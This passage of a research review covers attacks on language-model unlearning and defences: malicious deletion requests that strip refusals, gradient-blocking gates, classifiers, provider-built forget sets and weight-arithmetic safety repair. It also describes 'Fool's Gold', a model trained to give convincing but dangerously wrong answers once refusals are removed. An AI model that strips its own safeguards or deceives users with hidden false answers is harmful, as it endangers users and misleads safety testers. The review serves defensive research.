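Sealing failed more clearly in tests with the invented authors from TOFU, where Li and colleagues tried to stop models from learning facts about 20 authors. When the attacker and the developer used different facts about those authors, sealing gave the largest Qwen model no protection. The sealed model scored 92.9% on a measure of how easily it reproduced the facts, compared with 90.9% without sealing. When both used the same facts, the sealed model scored 45.1%. The first result is more relevant because a developer can't expect to know an attacker's examples in advance.

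The seal was also far from complete, since the average slope across the selected gates fell by only about a quarter in the one model where Li and colleagues measured it.

### Protecting a small part of the weights

Another design gives up some of the model's openness. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider releases most of the weights for anyone to train but can prevent changes to one small component. That component is a gate after the model's last main layer. It lets the model answer normally but blocks the training signal from harmful examples before it reaches the earlier layers.

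To build the gate, the developer collects the model's activations on harmful examples and finds directions that those activations barely use. Suppose the activations are (3, 0.1) for a harmful example and (3, 4) for a safe one. The gate divides the second number by the vector's length, which gives about 0.03 for the harmful example and 0.8 for the safe one. With a threshold of 0.1, only the safe example could train the model.

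Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on three sets of harmful examples. With the protection, the success rate of harmful requests did not change in any of the six cases. Without it, the rate rose from 1% to 74% in one case and from 3.5% to 78% in another.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can easily remove, replace or bypass the protected component. Someone who has all the weights of an ordinary open-weight model can do that. Huang and colleagues suggest encrypting the component or fusing it with neighbouring parts of the model, but they did not build a hardened version and try to break it. A gate that blocks gradients also does not stop an attacker from editing the weights directly, without training.

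The attacks also favoured the defence. For two of the three datasets, the researchers used the same 100 harmful examples to build the gate and to attack it. They warn that harmful examples that get past the gate can gradually distort the patterns it relies on. The gate can also block legitimate training. On the third dataset, it blocked 21% of safe examples for one model and 31% for the other.

### Giving false answers after refusals are removed

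The last design is meant to make a model's answers unreliable once an attacker has removed its refusals. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trains a model to behave normally as released, but to give convincing answers with a serious error after this attack.

The training simulates a direct edit to the weights that removes refusals, and rewards false answers only in the edited version. Separate losses keep the released version's refusals and ordinary answers close to the original's. Russinovich tested whether a model can learn this kind of hidden behaviour by training one to produce a harmless marker phrase only after the edit. The phrase appeared in 99.98% of the edited version's responses and 0.55% of the released version's.

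Russinovich then tested the defence on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the targets set in advance. After an attack removed the refusals, 51% to 90% of these seven models' answers contained an error that an automated judge rated as fatal to the procedure. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same kind of attack.

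An attacker can sometimes recover the truth by comparing many answers. Comparing 64 answers per request produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests to one model, and for considerably more with some others. The defence assumes that the attacker has no other source of correct information. It also fails if a clean copy of the model is public, so it can't protect a model that the developer has already released. The false answers may also appear less reliably after unlearning, because the training simulates a direct edit and unlearning changes the weights differently.

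The false answers may be dangerous. A wrong quantity or temperature could make a chemical procedure useless, but it could also cause an explosion that hurts people nearby. Russinovich says safe deployment would need stronger supervision of the false content than the study provides, and does not settle how to ensure the errors are safe.

Some people also remove refusals for good reasons, such as building a medical chatbot or studying what a model can do without its safeguards. Others may download an altered copy without knowing that the original developer trained it to deceive. Neither group would see any sign of which answers are false. A developer could warn users in the model's documentation, but later copies may not include the warning.

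False answers could also mislead people testing models for danger, who might remove the refusals, judge the written answers and conclude that the model lacks knowledge it still has. Multiple-choice tests should be less affected, because Russinovich deliberately left the underlying knowledge in place. But a check for hidden behaviour might flag the defence as tampering, because a model trained to change its behaviour after someone alters it closely resembles the sabotaged models that Gloaguen and colleagues built.

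## Screening requests and repairing models

A provider that controls training can inspect each deletion request, test the model after unlearning, and return to an earlier version if something has gone wrong. These defences are useful for hosted models and for developers who process deletion requests before publishing a new version of an open-weight model, but anyone who holds the weights can skip them.

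### Looking for refusals in deletion requests

The attacks got past filters that checked only whether a request contained the kind of material a provider might need to delete. Song and colleagues therefore built a classifier that looks for refusals. They trained BERT, a small language model that works well for sorting text, on 4,811 refusals that the protected model had given to harmful requests and as many Wikipedia summaries as harmless examples. For an improved version, they doubled both groups by adding disguised refusals to the refusals and false news stories about COVID-19 to the harmless examples.

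They measured recall, the share of malicious requests that the classifier detects. These are the results for refusals taken from LLaMA:

| Refusals disguised as | Original classifier (%) | Improved classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain refusals) | 100 | 100 |
| Personal information | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| More varied personal information | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| False news | 71.5 | 84.7 |
| Copyrighted text | 70.1 | 89.2 |
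| Average | 85.6 | 92.7 |

The disguised refusals used for testing had different source texts from the training examples, so the classifier had not just memorised them. But Song and colleagues used the same procedure to disguise both sets, and an attacker who hid refusals in some other way might get more of them past the classifier.

The classifier's recall on requests aimed at GPT-4o was above 97% in every test. GPT-4o's refusals are repetitive, with only 56 different wordings among 517 responses, compared with 345 among 509 for LLaMA. In two of the four tests, the classifier left fewer than the ten examples that OpenAI requires for a training job. In the other two, the remaining examples raised GPT-4o's harmfulness score only from 7.7% to 8.7%, or about three more unsafe responses out of 300.

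A classifier with high recall can still let through enough malicious requests to do damage. If an attacker submits 500 and the classifier detects 90% of them, 50 get through, and Song and colleagues found that a forget set of 50 refusals could raise harmfulness scores about fivefold. The actual damage might be smaller, since the requests that get through are probably the ones that look least like refusals. However, harmfulness also tended to rise when the researchers unlearned several batches of only 30 examples in succession. A provider should therefore count suspicious requests over time, because a small batch may be one of many.

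The study does not report a false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that the classifier wrongly rejects. The evaluation Song and colleagues published with their code also measures only recall. This is a serious omission, because a classifier that rejected every request would have perfect recall.

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 legitimate requests and 10 malicious ones. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier would flag 9 malicious requests and 100 legitimate ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would flag 500 legitimate requests. Wikipedia summaries are also easy to tell apart from malicious requests because they rarely contain anything like a refusal. Real deletion requests might include customer-service transcripts or private messages in which someone declines to help.

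A company can reduce the harm from false alarms by removing suspicious examples and processing the rest of the request. Liu and colleagues describe a version of this for classifiers, which drops examples whose gradients differ sharply from those of other examples in the same category. Accepting only data that exactly match the training set would work poorly for language models, because a person asking a company to forget their address is unlikely to know the exact sentence the model trained on.

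### Letting the provider build the forget set

A provider can avoid inspecting users' forget sets by not accepting them. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MAGE, in which a user submits only a name or a short description of what the model should forget. The provider then builds the training data from the model's own answers. This makes malicious data harder to submit, and users don't have to upload another copy of the private information they want removed.

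MAGE prompts the model ten times about the target, a named person or thing, and records which other names come up. For well-known people, it keeps names that appear in at least two of the ten answers, on the assumption that repeated mentions reflect something the model has memorised. It then prompts the model about those names in connection with the target to build a map of related facts. The model uses this map to generate questions about the target for the forget set and questions about its neighbours for a set of knowledge to preserve. If the target were Taylor Swift, the forget set could include a question about who released "Blank Space", and the other set could include one about a song by Ed Sheeran.

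Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with eight famous people as targets. The scores below range from 0 to 1. The trivia score comes from a general test, and the others measure how much of each correct answer the model still gave.

| Model | Facts about the target | Facts about related subjects | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| After gradient ascent with MAGE | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
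| After NPO with MAGE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

MAGE's forget sets worked at least as well here as sets other researchers had built from Wikipedia. With NPO, the Wikipedia-based sets left scores of 0.37 and 0.64 for facts about the target. Unlearning with MAGE's sets also removed a lot of other knowledge, and the trivia score fell by more than half. The MMLU score fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%, but it is the only one of these two scores that supports Li and colleagues' claim that MAGE preserves overall utility. NPO did similar damage with one of the Wikipedia-based sets, so the unlearning method probably caused at least part of this loss.

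The model may also omit a fact it has learned. When the target was one of TOFU's invented authors, MAGE recovered the author's birthplace, birth year, genre, awards and books, but missed the parents' jobs. Any fact missing from the map is also missing from the forget set. The search takes a moderate amount of computation, roughly 880 queries per famous person and 140 per invented author.

This design should block the attack that Song and colleagues tested, since users cannot submit a refusal. That is an inference from how the design works, because Li and colleagues did not test it against attempts to remove refusals. The protection would also depend on what the provider lets users name. If a provider accepted "declining requests about weapons" as something to forget, it would build the attacker's forget set itself, so it should limit requests to people, works and other specific things.

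### Damage to related knowledge

Even an honest request can remove too much. To measure how far the damage spreads, Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made two models forget 100 sets of Wikipedia passages and compared each model's perplexity before and after. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original level on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same subject and 2.4 times on unrelated subjects. Accuracy on questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. NPO did much less damage, but it also caused much less forgetting.

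The same fading pattern appears in Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*. They took the WMDP biology questions as a starting point and wrote about 353,000 further questions on subjects at varying distances from them. For subjects at distance x, they define the ripple effect as

ripple(x) = average accuracy before unlearning − average accuracy after unlearning

If a model's accuracy on questions about vaccines falls from 80% to 65% after it unlearns anthrax, the ripple effect at the distance between those two subjects is 15 points. All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct did the most harm close to the target. With nearly all of them, the loss shrank as distance grew, but TAR caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier MMLU tests of the same models had shown little loss because MMLU contains few questions about the subjects most likely to be affected.

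A provider may be able to identify risky requests before carrying them out. Su and colleagues trained a simple predictor to rank combinations of forget sets and other subjects by expected damage, using text features such as how similar the two are in meaning. Its rankings correlated with the actual damage from gradient ascent at up to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. A separate analysis of Llama found correlations of only 0.54 to 0.59 across three unlearning methods, so the predictor is better suited to choosing which requests to examine first than to approving them automatically.

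Checking for similarity of meaning will miss some risks, because a model may represent two apparently unrelated things in overlapping ways, so that forgetting one damages the other. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this with requests that name only things a provider would be willing to remove. An independent model graded answers about the attacker's real targets from 0 to 1. The average grade fell by 0.33 across the experiments, compared with 0.05 after the same number of randomly chosen requests. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's grade for knowledge about demographic groups fell from 0.85 to 0.28.

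This attack removes knowledge rather than refusals, but losing knowledge can also make a model comply with requests it previously refused. In one example, the original model declined to describe Nintendo as a medical technology company. After the attack damaged its knowledge of Nintendo, the model complied and invented a justification. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a provider can't rely on name-only requests to keep a model safe.

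The same researchers propose a defence called SAUP. Before unlearning, the provider compares the model's internal representations of the items requested for unlearning with those of items it wants to protect, and marks any protected items that overlap strongly. After unlearning, the provider retrains the model on the marked items while continuing to suppress the requested ones.

These aims conflict, because a training step that restores a protected item may also restore a deleted one. Let g_V be the gradient of the loss on protected items and g_U the gradient of the loss on deleted items. When the two point in broadly the same direction, SAUP removes the shared part:

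g_new = g_V − [(g_V · g_U) / (g_U · g_U)] g_U

For example, if g_V is (3, 1) and g_U is (2, 0), the fraction is 6/4 = 1.5, and g_new is (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1). A small descent step using g_new still lowers the loss on protected items but, to a first approximation, leaves the loss on deleted items unchanged.

SAUP brought the grade for demographic groups back up from 0.28 to 0.78, while the grade for the deleted items rose only from 0.38 to 0.46. It was less selective when Llama had unlearned general facts with NPO, raising the grade for the protected items from 0.49 to 0.74 and the grade for the deleted items from 0.29 to 0.59. The deleted items had originally scored 0.83, so the repair undid more than half of the deletion. A provider legally required to remove those items might then no longer be complying.

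A provider could instead check the model's answers for damage after unlearning. With one question per item, this simpler check failed to flag 25% to 35% of the items that SAUP had marked as vulnerable on Llama. With three questions per item, it failed to flag 5% to 18%. Some of those items may not have been damaged, so these figures are not strictly miss rates, but they suggest that a provider should ask about each protected item in several ways.

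### Checks before releasing an unlearned model

Screening will miss some requests, so the provider also needs to test each unlearned model before users can access it. *SAUL* (2026), which presents an unlearning method, recommends assessing the risks of each use, trying harder to recover the deleted material, and confirming that the model still works for harmless purposes, but it does not test these steps as a procedure. The table combines these recommendations with steps from other research.

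| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Screen the request for refusals | Song and colleagues tested this, but reported only recall |
| Estimate damage to related knowledge | Su and colleagues tested predictions, and SAUP includes a tested check of internal representations |
| Test refusals on harmful requests | Researchers use these tests to measure attacks, but their use as a condition for release is a recommendation |
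| Test general and related abilities | Rinberg and colleagues tested this as a way to find damage, and its use as a condition for release is a recommendation |
| Compare the results with the previous version | Researchers do this in experiments, but the threshold for blocking a release is a judgement |
| Restore the previous version if a test fails | Liu and colleagues describe this as a defence, and it remains a recommendation for attacks on refusals |

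Refusal tests are essential because the other measures can miss the attack. The models that Song and colleagues altered kept most of their general abilities, so a provider that tested only utility would have approved them. Su and colleagues also warn that a model's refusals can change while its perplexity stays the same.

Comparing the trained model with the previous version matters more than setting an absolute pass mark. Suppose a provider sends the same 300 harmful requests to both versions, and the older one gives 23 unsafe responses, or 7.7%. A difference of up to about 4 percentage points could easily be chance. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe responses rose by about 9 points after the unlearning attack, so this comparison would probably have caught the attack, even though a rate of 17% might look acceptable by itself. OpenAI checked the trained model, and the model passed despite the attack.

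A provider that compares each version only with the one before could miss a gradual decline in safety. If ten unlearning jobs each add 2 points to the harmfulness score, no single job stands out, but the total rise is 20 points. The provider should therefore also compare every new version with a fixed reference, such as the last one to receive full safety training. It should also change the test requests from time to time, or it may only be measuring how the model handles a familiar list.

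Restoring an earlier version is straightforward if the provider has kept the weights, which took up about 15 gigabytes for each model in Su and colleagues' experiments. But the earlier version still contains everything that people with legitimate requests wanted removed, so the provider would have to run those deletions again without the suspicious ones. This would be quicker if the provider had processed requests in small batches and saved the weights after each.

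Testing before release also keeps the old model in service longer. This protects users from a model that has lost its refusals, but leaves personal data exposed. A provider could reduce that exposure by filtering the affected person's name or address from responses until the new version passes. This is a sensible stopgap, though none of these studies tested it.

### Restoring safety

A provider may have to repair its current model because it discovered the damage only after release, or because returning to an earlier version would undo too many legitimate deletions. The obvious method is more safety training, but in the earlier comparison, no repair method worked reliably on every model. Safety training also takes time, and if the damaged model stays online meanwhile, users can get harmful answers.

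More safety training can also damage a model's other abilities. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further to resist hostile prompts. The model then responded safely to 92% of one set of these prompts, up from 81%, but its score on a reasoning test fell from 68.3% to 20.0%.

Their alternative is to restore safety by arithmetic on the weights, much like task-vector subtraction in reverse. They begin with a model that has good safety training and make a copy that complies with harmful requests. Subtracting the unsafe weights from the safe ones gives a safety vector:

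δ = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

An older method called RESTA adds this vector directly to a model that has lost its safety. The trouble is that the vector also contains changes that have nothing to do with safety and can interfere with ordinary tasks. LSSF tries to filter these out. It runs 128 harmful requests and their refusals through the safe model, records the activations in each layer, and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then keeps only the part of the safety vector that lies along those directions:

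θ_repaired = θ_damaged + αPδ

Here P discards the directions unrelated to safety, and α sets how much to add. If δ is (4, 3) and only the first direction relates to safety, Pδ is (4, 0). LSSF would change only the first weight, while RESTA would change both.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on models that had stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on medical questions mixed with harmful examples. The first three numeric columns give refusal rates on different sets of harmful requests, and the last shows how closely the model's medical answers matched the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

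| Method | AdvBench (%) | HarmfulQA (%) | CATQA (%) | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 11 | 49 | 12 | 0.44 |
| VLGuard (during fine-tuning) | 98 | 62 | 34 | 0.42 |
| Lisa (during fine-tuning) | 94 | 99 | 98 | 0.21 |
| RESTA (after fine-tuning) | 91 | 99 | 97 | 0.18 |
| LSSF (after fine-tuning) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0.42 |

LSSF restored nearly all the refusals with little loss of medical performance. RESTA and Lisa restored most of them too, but their medical scores fell by more than half. The differences were smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where RESTA scored 0.34 on medical answers and LSSF 0.42. In the experiment with hostile prompts, adding only the filtered safety component gave Llama the same 92% rate of safe responses as the extra training, while its reasoning score stayed at 68.5%.

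A provider could prepare the safety component in advance, since it comes from the original safe model. Repair would then only require adding the component to the model's weights and testing the result, which should leave users exposed for much less time than new safety training would. Zhou and colleagues do not measure how much time this saves. The provider would also have to create an unsafe copy of its own model and keep it from being stolen.

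The main uncertainty is whether LSSF works after unlearning. It assumes that a damaged model has moved away from safety in much the same directions as the copy trained on harmful answers. Unlearning refusals might move the weights in different directions, and the added component would then leave part of the damage unrepaired. Zhou and colleagues also tested only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and say that their budget did not allow them to test Llama's 405-billion-parameter version.

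After any repair, the provider should repeat the tests for refusals, ordinary abilities and deleted material, because SAUP's results show that restoring one thing can bring back another. If customers can fine-tune the model, the provider should also test a fine-tuned copy, since some repaired models have become unsafe again after training on harmless conversations.
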